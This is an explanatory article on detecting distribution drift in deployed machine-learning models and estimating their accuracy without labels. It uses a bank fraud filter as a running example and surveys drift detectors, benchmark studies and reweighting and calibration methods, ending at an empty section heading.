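# Monitoring deployed machine-learning models under distribution drift and choosing when and on what to retrain them

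## Why deployed models lose accuracy and how they are maintained

A machine-learning model is a function that engineers fit to past examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs, then apply to new inputs whose correct outputs are still unknown. A deployed model runs on live inputs. Its parameters stay fixed until someone updates them, but customer behavior, prices and criminals' methods keep changing. Accuracy can therefore fall without any fault in the software, because the same function gives correct outputs for a smaller share of inputs than it did at release.

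Suppose a bank trains a fraud filter on card payments made between January and June. The input X is what the bank knows at the moment of payment, such as the amount, the merchant, the country and the time since the card's last use. The output Y is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. The filter gives each payment a probability of fraud, and the bank blocks payments above a threshold. The bank tests the filter on held-out payments from the same six months, and it misclassifies 1.5% of them. The error rate is 1% on domestic payments, which make up 90% of the traffic, and 6% on foreign ones. The bank checks the filter again in November.

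### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of payment and correct answer. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Drift is any change in this joint distribution over time, and it is classified by which factor changes. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), which compares how different model designs age, uses the standard division into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

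In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. By November, the foreign share of the bank's payments has grown from 10% to 30%, but a foreign payment with given features is still as likely to be fraudulent as it was in spring. The filter's error rate remains 1% on domestic payments and 6% on foreign ones. Its overall error rate still rises from 1.5% to 2.5% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6%), because foreign payments now make up more of the traffic.

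In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose the police arrest a gang, and fraud drops from 2% to 1% of payments while the remaining fraud looks the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud shrink by the same factor for every payment, here (0.01/0.99) ÷ (0.02/0.98), or about 0.49. If a payment had a 50% probability of being fraudulent before the arrests, an identical payment now has a probability of about 33%. The model still ranks payments in the same order, but its fraud probabilities are all too high. Much of the evidence from real deployments shows this pattern of stable rankings and inaccurate probabilities.

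Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, once fraudsters find out that small grocery orders go unchecked, a €15 grocery payment that was nearly always genuine in spring is often theft. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), by the common factor above, so the term "concept drift" is best kept for changes that no such rescaling can undo. Fraud is a difficult case because fraudsters react to the filter. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this adversarial drift and adds that fraudsters sometimes retry old tricks to see whether the system still catches them.

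Any of the three can come suddenly, slowly or in cycles:

| | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The bank takes over a travel company's card customers in one weekend | Shopping on foreign sites spreads over several years | Customers travel every August |
| Label shift | An arrest halves fraud overnight | Better card security pushes fraud down year by year | The same frauds swell each December |
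| Concept drift | Thieves start using a previously safe merchant | Thieves move step by step to smaller amounts | Thieves return to a trick they had dropped |

Holzinger and Colletti note that real drift usually combines different kinds. In November, the bank may well face more foreign payments, fewer frauds and a new method of fraud at once.

### When the data feed is broken

Some changes in the inputs come from data errors rather than changes in the world. If a payment processor starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, a €40 purchase arrives as 4,000 and the filter blocks it. A statistical test on the inputs finds a large change in P(X), just as it would under covariate shift. Retraining on this feed would be a mistake because the new filter would work only until the bug was fixed.

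*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022), an account of Amazon's commercial monitoring service, describes faults of this sort as common in industry and easy to overlook. Its examples include a switch from feet to inches and an upstream service that stops converting a category into the columns of zeros and ones that the model needs. Reverting the upstream change may be the quickest remedy for these faults. In another example, a lender made the applicant's age optional, and blanks began to appear in a field that had always been full. Those blanks are genuine and permanent, so the model should probably adapt. Input statistics alone do not separate such cases, so somebody has to find the cause first. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of diagnostic software, accordingly treats retraining as an option to consider after that investigation, not as an automatic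 response.

### Label delay

The bank cannot compute the filter's November error rate in November, because the correct answers arrive late. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its correct answer becomes known. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working card-fraud system, the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took a week to ten days. Genuine payments take even longer to label. Customers rarely tell the bank that a purchase was fine, so most of these payments count as genuine only after a fixed period has passed, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains.

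Card issuers set a deadline for disputes, which limits how long a bank must wait to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model, insurance claims can take months to years to settle, and some clinical outcomes take years to appear. With a 120-day window, the bank can't finish judging its model on November's payments until the end of March.

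Late answers alone would still give the bank an accurate picture of the past. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this harmless lag from bias, which appears when the arrival of an answer depends on the answer itself or on the model's decision. The bank faces both kinds of bias. Confirmed frauds arrive before confirmed genuine payments, so a score computed after ten days would rest almost entirely on frauds. Blocked payments never go through, so customers cannot dispute them, and the bank may never learn which blocks were false alarms. One way around this is to audit a random subset of payments.

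Delayed labels in a data stream also prolong the loss of accuracy after drift. Most drift detectors for such streams track whether predictions were right or wrong, so they can't react until the true labels arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) compared results on the same stream of 100,000 examples with and without delay. Alarms clustered directly after each change when there was no delay. When labels were delayed, accuracy stayed below 50%, the score expected from random guessing, for longer stretches. Fraud teams face this problem because they mostly diagnose drift only after errors have increased, according to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019).

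### The maintenance cycle

Teams respond to these problems in a loop. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019) describes an early blueprint from Amazon. One component monitors the incoming data and another monitors the predictions. A "joiner" matches each late answer to its prediction. A policy engine decides whether to keep the model, retrain it or restore an older one from a store of past models. For the bank, the loop involves five decisions.

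1. Raise an alarm. The bank notices that November's payments or the filter's scores differ from the spring's, and decides whether the difference deserves attention.
2. Measure the damage. Much drift is harmless. The bank needs to know whether this is harmful shift, meaning drift that raises the error beyond a tolerance it has set, and it must usually find out before most answers are in.
3. Choose data. Investigators can check only so many payments a month, which is the label budget. A selection rule decides which payments they check and which examples go into training.
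4. Decide whether to retrain. Retraining means any update of the parameters on newer data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which starts from the existing parameters. It costs money and carries risk, and the bank weighs both against the staleness cost, the loss from continuing with the old filter.
5. Release or reject the new model. A retrained filter can be worse than its predecessor. The bank may first give it a small share of live payments, a canary release, and keep the old filter ready for a rollback.

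The decisions depend on one another. Diethe and colleagues ask, for instance, how far back the training data should reach. Recent examples are usually more relevant, but in retail the same quarter of last year may be a better guide than last month. A team that mistakes recurring drift for a lasting change can therefore discard data it will need next.

### One identity for two jobs

Importance sampling serves two of these decisions: measuring the damage and choosing the training data. It means drawing some items more often than others and then weighting each one to correct for the uneven drawing. Let h(x) be any quantity attached to an item x, such as 1 if the filter errs on it and 0 if not. Let p be the distribution of interest, and q the proposal distribution, the one the team actually draws from. Then

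E_p[h] = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · h(x) · p(x)/q(x) = E_q[h · p/q]

The average of h(x) under p equals the average of h(x)p(x)/q(x) under q, where p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The identity requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x)h(x) is nonzero, because weighting cannot account for items that the team never draws.

In the November traffic, 70% of payments are domestic and 30% are foreign, and most errors are among the foreign ones. If investigators can check 1,000 payments, the bank draws from the two groups with equal chance, about 500 each. The investigators should find around 5 errors among the domestic payments and 30 among the foreign. The raw rate, 35 in 1,000 or 3.5%, is too high because the sample contains too many foreign payments. Weighting domestic payments by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and foreign payments by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 gives (5 × 1.4 + 30 × 0.6)/1,000 = 2.5%, the true figure. The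 standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for a simple random sample of the same size. This gain is modest, but it grows when errors are concentrated in a smaller share of the traffic.

In training, h is the model's loss on an example, or the gradient of that loss. The team can then draw informative examples more often without changing the objective it is minimising. It can also let q be the old labelled data and p the live traffic. Weights of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for domestic payments and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for foreign ones then make the spring data match November's mix. This reweighting is valid only under covariate shift. If the fraudsters have changed their methods, the spring labels are wrong for November, and reweighting the inputs does not correct them.

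### How common decay is, and how fast

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to count how often models lose accuracy over time. The researchers paired each of 32 datasets (15 on airport delays, 11 on share prices, 4 on hospital waiting times and 2 on the weather in Basel) with each of four standard model types, giving 128 pairs. Across 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date, tested it on data from a random number of days after that date, and divided the squared error by the error at training time. They reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

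That number should be read with care because all the tasks were regressions, meaning forecasts of a quantity, and the paper gives no threshold for what counted as degradation. The datasets were free of abrupt changes by design, which makes the result more striking but less representative. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift, since on one dataset a ridge regression stayed accurate for years while a neural network broke down after one. That conclusion seems too strong. A fixed function has a fixed expected error as long as the joint distribution stays fixed, so lasting decay implies some kind of drift, even if no one can see it in a plot of the data. The comparison does show that the same drift can badly degrade one model and leave another accurate.

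Studies from 2025 and 2026 that track single models over real time show more varied results. Many report AUROC (also written ROC-AUC or AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports the fastest fall among them, from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, for a classifier predicting engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. A score below chance suggests that the relation between question and engagement had partly reversed. Retraining every quarter produced clear recoveries.

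*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested an unchanged fraud detector over four successive periods. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. The steepest drop came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. That change in the fraud rate alone could lower precision at a given threshold by at most about 11%, so most of the loss must have another cause. Retrained versions performed better in every period but also declined over time.

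Hospital models tend to decay in ways that are harder to notice. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration computes for more than five million patients a year to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. By the end of 2020, precision among the tenth of patients with the highest scores had dropped from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 additional false alarms. AUROC and overall accuracy stayed stable, so a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed the drop. Nearly all of it can be explained by the outcome rate, which fell from 3.8% to 3.0% during the pandemic. The score always flags a tenth of patients, and it caught about 48% of true cases both before and after the drop, so its precision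 had to fall with the outcome rate. Removing the inputs that had shifted most did not help, which is consistent with this explanation.

The same split between ranking and level appears in two Australian studies of models that predict, when a patient arrives in the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it unchanged on data from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, up from 0.860 in the training period. But its forecast of the beds needed each day, the sum of the patients' probabilities, was off by an average of 7.42 beds, compared with 4.02 when the model was retrained every six months. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*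 (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking declined too at a children's hospital. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. A version retrained weekly had an AUROC of 0.838 and a bed error of 1.78 in 2024.

Some old models still ranked patients well by risk. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong public hospitals, a model trained only on 2008 patients had an AUROC of 0.852 on 2018 patients. A model trained on 2017 patients reached 0.878, and the highest score, 0.881, came from training on 2013 data. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, based on a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, offers a reason for this stability. Of 37 adjusted associations between a risk factor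 and death, 15 differed significantly between eras, yet the model ranked patients as well as before because the changes partly offset one another. The baseline risk did change, but a team can re-estimate it without refitting the rest of the model. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a similar case, a model of severe tooth loss frozen in 2016. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it overpredicted, with 79 cases occurring for every 100 predicted.

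Accuracy also does not have to decline steadily. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use on 16 series and found no gradual decline common to all of them. A retraining date fixed in advance would not have suited either of two machines in the study, because the error on one jumped in the first weeks and later fell as the load came to resemble the training data again, while the error on the other jumped between weeks 20 and 25.

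The choice of model also affects how fast accuracy falls. Holzinger and Colletti trained image classifiers on a century of American school portraits and tested them on later years. Convolutional networks, which pick out small local details, started highest at about 93% accuracy and lost almost 14 points. A plain network without that built-in preference for local detail started at 69% and lost 7 points. When the task was sorting research abstracts by subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC, which Holzinger and Colletti attribute to a pretrained language model that already encoded the topics. The model that scores best at release may therefore be a poor choice for a team that rarely retrains.

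*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested whether models could anticipate drift, either by averaging their past versions or by extrapolating from past changes in their parameters. On tasks ranging from news summarisation to satellite images, no method consistently beat the most recent model. Newer data did help. On news from March 2012 onward, a summarisation model trained only in January 2012 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 30% higher than one updated every month.

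## Detecting that data or errors have changed

Drift detectors monitor either a model's inputs or its errors. A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference window, a stored set of inputs from a period when the model worked well. It needs no labels, so the bank can test November's payments in November. An error monitor tracks which predictions were right and raises an alarm when errors become more frequent. It measures accuracy directly but is subject to label delay. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) adds that input tests are more prone to false alarms, while error monitors can miss changes that have not yet affected performance.

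### Comparing recent inputs with a reference window

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share in the recent window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 62% of 1,000 spring payments and 54% of 1,000 November payments are for €50 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other amount. Then D = 0.08. If both samples came from the same distribution, D would exceed about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm.

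Testing features separately misses changes in how they combine. If large amounts and late hours used to be unrelated and now occur together, each feature can still have the same distribution as before. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) therefore recommends feature-by-feature KS tests for changes in the mean, after simulating changes in the means, variances and covariances of 100 features.

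Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. Teams often apply it to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents an image, a text or a transaction. A kernel function scores the similarity of two embeddings, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference window) + (average similarity within the recent window) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows)

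If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, MMD² is 0.06. To check whether chance could explain this value, the team pools the two windows, splits the pool at random 1,000 times and recomputes MMD² for each split. If 12 of the splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value (the chance of a value at least this large if nothing has changed) is about 1.2%.

A third option is a domain classifier, a model trained to tell old data from new. The team labels spring payments 0 and November payments 1, trains the classifier on half of each group and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than chance. On 1,000 held-out payments, half from each period, 526 or more correct answers would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Investigators can then start with the payments the classifier assigned to November with the most confidence.

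Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on two datasets of small images after adding noise, rotating images, removing classes and making other changes. KS tests on the class probabilities from an existing classifier gave the best results, detecting 47% of the changes from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. The domain classifier detected 21% and 67%. A team that already has a classifier can therefore start by testing its outputs, which takes almost no extra work.

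### Following the errors

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors a model's error rate. After i predictions, DDM computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. A new model then trains only on examples that arrived after the warning.

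Suppose the bank's filter has an error rate of 1.5% over 10,000 labelled payments, so s_min is about 0.12 percentage points. The error rate then rises to 2.5%. If errors arrive at exactly these rates, the warning comes after about 1,400 more payments and the alarm after about 3,400. If there were 100,000 earlier payments instead, the alarm would come after about 8,400 more payments, because a long history dilutes the recent errors in the running average.

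Gama and colleagues used DDM to choose the training data for a decision tree that predicted whether the price in the Australian electricity market would rise or fall. The tree's error on the final day was 10.4%, compared with 18.7% when they trained it on all past data. An exhaustive search for the best starting week also reached 10.4%. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single time.

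The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the running mean. *NOMAD* (2025) gives the standard form. With x̄_t as the mean up to time t and δ as a tolerance for small fluctuations,

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed over t = 1 to T

The test raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its past minimum by more than a threshold λ. A smaller λ gives faster detection but more false alarms.

Default settings can make the test nearly useless for rare errors. CapyMOA, a data-stream library, sets δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, with a forgetting factor of 0.9999 that slightly shrinks the accumulated sum at every step. When the filter's error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, each payment adds at most 0.005 on average (0.025 − 0.015 − 0.005). At a steady gain of 0.005 per payment, the shrinking makes the sum level off at 50, so only a chance cluster of errors would take it over the threshold. With λ = 10, the alarm would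 come after a little over 2,000 payments.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, does not require the team to choose a window length. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It repeats four steps:

1. Grow the window by adding the newest result, 0 or 1.
2. Split the window into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁, trying many split points.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts at each split with a bound ε.
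4. If a difference exceeds ε, raise an alarm and cut the oldest results from the window. Repeat the comparison until no split exceeds its bound.

A common form of the bound is

ε = √(2vL/m) + 2L/(3m)

where m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), v is the variance of the results in the window, and L = ln(2(n₀ + n₁)/c). The parameter c limits the rate of false alarms; 0.002 is a typical value. While errors are stable, the window keeps growing and the bound tightens. After a change, the cut removes results that no longer describe the present.

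If a window holds 1,000 older payments with 15 errors and 1,000 newer ones with 25, the error rates differ by 1 percentage point. This is below the bound of about 5.3 points, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. With 20,000 payments on each side and the same error rates, the bound falls to about 0.95 points, and ADWIN drops the older payments. If the older part holds 100,000 payments, about 9,000 newer ones are enough for ADWIN to drop it.

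### Window length, thresholds and repeated tests

The number of payments in a window determines how small a change a two-sample test can detect. With 100 payments in each window, the KS threshold at the 5% level is about 0.19, so the gap of 0.08 in payment amounts raises no alarm. With 100,000 in each, the threshold is 0.006, and even a gap of 0.01 raises an alarm. A very large window therefore raises alarms for changes too small to matter. A long window also delays detection. If November's pattern begins halfway through the window, the gap of 0.08 shrinks to 0.04.

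Teams can set thresholds by running the detector on data known to be stable. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of radio networks, tuned a Page–Hinkley test on 20 stable traces so that it gave no more false alarms than a newer detector. The tuned test took 572 samples on average to detect a change, compared with 462 for the newer detector. Coverage, the study's measure of reliability, was still practically the same with either detector when the system kept and reorganised its older data after an alarm.

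Testing more features produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 independent tests on unchanged data give 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The average is still 5 if the features are correlated, but the alarms then tend to come in groups.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 100 features, a test signals a change only if its p-value is below 0.0005, rather than 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the batch at 5% or less, but it also raises the KS threshold for two windows of 1,000 payments from 0.061 to about 0.091, so the gap of 0.08 no longer counts as a change.

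False alarms also accumulate from batch to batch. Amazon's monitoring service, which Nigenda and colleagues describe, analyses data in hourly batches. A team that tests 100 features every hour at the 5% level would get about 120 false alarms a day. If it corrects for the number of features so that each batch has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it still gets 1.2 a day, or about 36 a month. Daily tests would reduce that to 1.5 a month but slow the response. Sequential tests, discussed later, control the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period.

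### How the detectors compare

Real data streams seldom come with a record of when drift began. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) therefore shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted changes at random points. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. The table gives the detectors' average F1 scores at finding abrupt changes. SEED is another error monitor, and ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs.

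| Detector | High values of a feature removed (change in inputs) | Feature columns reordered | One class made rarer (label shift) | One class relabelled (concept drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ABCD(X) detects reordered columns almost perfectly, the sort of fault a broken data feed produces, but it is useless when only the labels change. Most scores were low, even though Cerqueira and colleagues had tuned the detectors on other datasets and supplied every label immediately. A detector based on a moving average of errors caught 97% to 100% of changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

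The benchmark is a harsh test of the detectors in one respect. The classifier kept learning throughout each trial, so its errors could subside as it adapted, leaving less for the detectors to find. The bank's filter has fixed parameters, so it would keep making the new errors.

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran ten detectors at their default settings on 16 streams, including INSECTS, a set of real sensor recordings with documented change points. ADWIN ranked first for the share of changes detected and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual changes were mostly harder to detect than abrupt ones.

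Changing the monitored model can reverse a ranking of drift detectors. On one artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, but only 1,408 when it monitored a decision tree. Cerqueira and colleagues report that rankings stayed largely the same across five classifiers, but Page–Hinkley scored 0.06 or less with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth, where it tied for second place. A bank choosing a detector should therefore test it on past errors from its own filter, with the labels delayed as they would be in practice.

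### Why a detected change is not a loss of accuracy

Inputs can change without making the model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their drift tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a statistically significant but harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

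Changes in a model's data can be only weakly linked to changes in its performance. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment on radio signals in which each detector was set to give 5% false alarms on familiar data. A test on the network's internal activations flagged 59% of windows from a new type of radio channel, although the model's error there had hardly changed. A test on the inputs flagged 43% of windows from a harmless condition but only 13% from one in which performance had severely degraded. Averaging over five windows raised the alarm rates on harmless data to 60% for activations and 53% for inputs, because using more data made the tests better at detecting all changes, including harmless ones.

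Concept drift, such as the new grocery fraud, presents the opposite problem, because P(Y | X) can change while P(X) stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why no input test can detect this. The distribution of any statistic computed from the inputs depends only on P(X), so it stays the same if P(X) does. The same is true of the filter's scores and embeddings, since a fixed model computes both from the inputs.

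*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which the link between interference with work and treatment weakened over 20 steps. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but the KS p-values stayed well above 0.05 throughout. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, stayed far below its alert level.

A team that has labels can test directly whether the model is performing worse. The method in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) tests whether the model's average loss has changed and traces the change to particular features. If labels are unavailable, the team needs a further assumption about where the model makes mistakes.

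### Alarms for regions of low accuracy

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, assume covariate shift, under which the model remains inaccurate in the regions where it was inaccurate before. Their detector raises an alarm only when more of the data falls into those regions.

To find the regions, they run the model on labelled test data and mark each prediction 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. A decision tree then learns to predict these marks from the inputs. Each leaf of the tree is a region defined by simple conditions, and it counts as low-accuracy if the model is less accurate there than overall. In US census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, one such region contained people who were not living with a spouse and worked more than 84 hours a week. The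 model was right for 40% of them, compared with 87.8% overall.

Let R_train be the share of training data in low-accuracy regions and R_new the share of recent data there. The detector raises an alarm if both of these conditions hold:

(R_new − R_train)/R_train > 0.5 and R_new > θ

The second condition prevents alarms over tiny groups. Dong and colleagues set θ to the share at which the model's performance has dropped by 10%.

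In the bank's case, foreign payments would form a low-accuracy region, with an error rate of 6%. Their share grows from 10% to 30%, so the detector raises an alarm if θ is below 30%. If their share fell to 3% instead, a two-sample test on large windows would still raise an alarm. The low-accuracy detector would not, which is correct because the filter's overall error would fall from 1.5% to 1.15%.

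In two batches of the census data, accuracy likewise rose slightly, from 87.8% to 88.6%, when the share of data in low-accuracy regions fell, and dropped to 79.3% when that share rose.

Dong and colleagues then compared detectors on 100 batches of simulated images of materials under strain, half with harmless drift and half with harmful drift. Their detector classified 98% of the batches correctly. The KS test and a standard form of MMD scored about 50%, no better than chance. Classifier-based tests and an MMD with a learned kernel also scored well, but took about 100 times as much computing time. The task was fairly clear-cut, since only the harmful batches came from conditions that the training data did not cover.

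On three other datasets, covering incomes, house prices and electricity use, the team used the low-accuracy detector to choose when to retrain and which examples to label. This took about 14% of the expert labels and 11% of the retraining time needed with the KS test, and accuracy was comparable.

The method fails if its assumption is wrong. For example, grocery payments were a region of high accuracy in spring, so a new kind of grocery fraud would raise no alarm. A tree built on old labelled data also cannot map regions that those data did not contain. For that case, Dong and colleagues offer a fuller version that also has experts label a random 20% of each new batch. In a stress test where almost half of the live data's distributions were absent from training, the fuller version led to higher accuracy in four of nine comparisons and roughly equal accuracy in the other five. In the ordinary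 experiments, it did not improve accuracy and used about three times as many labels.

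## Estimating accuracy when no labels are available

Dong and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when more of the data falls into regions where a model makes many mistakes. To estimate accuracy from the same information, they multiply the model's old accuracy in each region by that region's share of the new data and add up the results.

Suppose the bank has a second model, which predicts whether a customer will close their account within six months, so the bank must wait six months to check a prediction. Long-standing customers, group A, made up 80% of the old data, and the model was right about 95% of them. Recent customers, group B, made up 20%, and it was right about 70% of them. Its overall accuracy was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. An advertising campaign then changes the shares to 40% group A and 60% group B. If accuracy within each group has not changed, overall accuracy is now 0.4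 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Four approaches can produce this estimate without new labels, each relying on a different assumption.

### Reweighting old labelled data

Importance weighting uses old inputs with their labels and new inputs without labels. Each old example gets an importance weight w(x), which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in group A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 in group B. If r_i is 1 when the model was right about old example i and 0 when it was wrong, then

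estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) · r_i

Of 1,000 old customers, the model was right about 760 of the 800 in group A and 140 of the 200 in group B. With weights of 0.5 for group A and 3 for group B, the estimated accuracy is (0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140)/1,000 = 80%.

Real inputs rarely fall into two neat groups, so teams usually get the weights from a domain classifier, the model that learns to tell old data from new. If d(x) is the probability it gives that x is new,

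w(x) = (n_old/n_new) · d(x)/(1 − d(x))

With 1,000 customers from each period, group A contains 800 old and 400 new customers. A good classifier therefore gives each customer in group A a 1/3 probability of being new, and the formula gives a weight of 0.5. In group B, the probability is 600/800, or 3/4, and the weight is 3.

The method assumes covariate shift and needs old examples of every kind of input that now occurs. Suppose a tenth of the new customers come from a country where the bank had no customers before. The bank has no old examples from that country to weight, so even if the model is 80% accurate on everyone else, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

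Large weights also make the estimate noisy. In the example, 200 old customers account for 60% of the estimate, and its standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 freshly labelled customers. The weights also become harder to estimate as the number of input features grows. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proposes a new way to compute weights and tests it with linear models on data in which only a few features had shifted. Weights from a domain classifier gave poor estimates when performance had changed a lot. The new method's power to detect changes was 0.848, compared with about 0.14 for the others.

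### Averaging calibrated confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each prediction. A model is calibrated if, among predictions with confidence s, a share s is correct. Averaging over all predictions then gives

accuracy = average confidence

One way to estimate a model's accuracy without new labels is to average its confidence on the new inputs. This needs only the model's outputs on those inputs, plus old labelled data for checking and correcting the calibration. For example, if the model's confidence is 0.95 for customers in group A and 0.70 for those in group B, and 40% of customers in deployment are in group A and 60% in group B, the estimated accuracy is 0.80.

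*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if confidence scores are calibrated, their average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and converges on the true value as the number of predictions grows. It also derives confidence intervals by treating each prediction's confidence as its probability of being correct. For 500 customers, 200 with a confidence of 0.95 and 300 with 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 76.7% to 83.3%. In simulations with calibrated scores, such intervals contained the batch's true accuracy about 95% of the time.

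Neural networks are often overconfident. If the model's confidence were 98% in group A and 85% in group B, its average confidence in deployment would be 90.2%, which overestimates accuracy by about 10 points. The difference-of-confidences method (DoC) starts from the old accuracy and adjusts it by the change in average confidence. The old average confidence would have been 95.4%, so DoC gives 90% − (95.4% − 90.2%) = 84.8%. This removes only about half of the error, because the model is more overconfident about group B than about group A.

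Calibration on old data can also fail under covariate shift. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 for every customer. It is calibrated on the old data, where 90% of its predictions are right, but only 80% are right after the campaign. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) introduces PAPE, which corrects for this. PAPE uses a domain classifier to compute importance weights for the old data, then refits the calibration on the weighted data. In the weighted data, 80% of the predictions are right, so PAPE lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80. The bank keeps the model's original predictions and uses the corrected confidence only for monitoring.

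### Counting predictions above a confidence threshold

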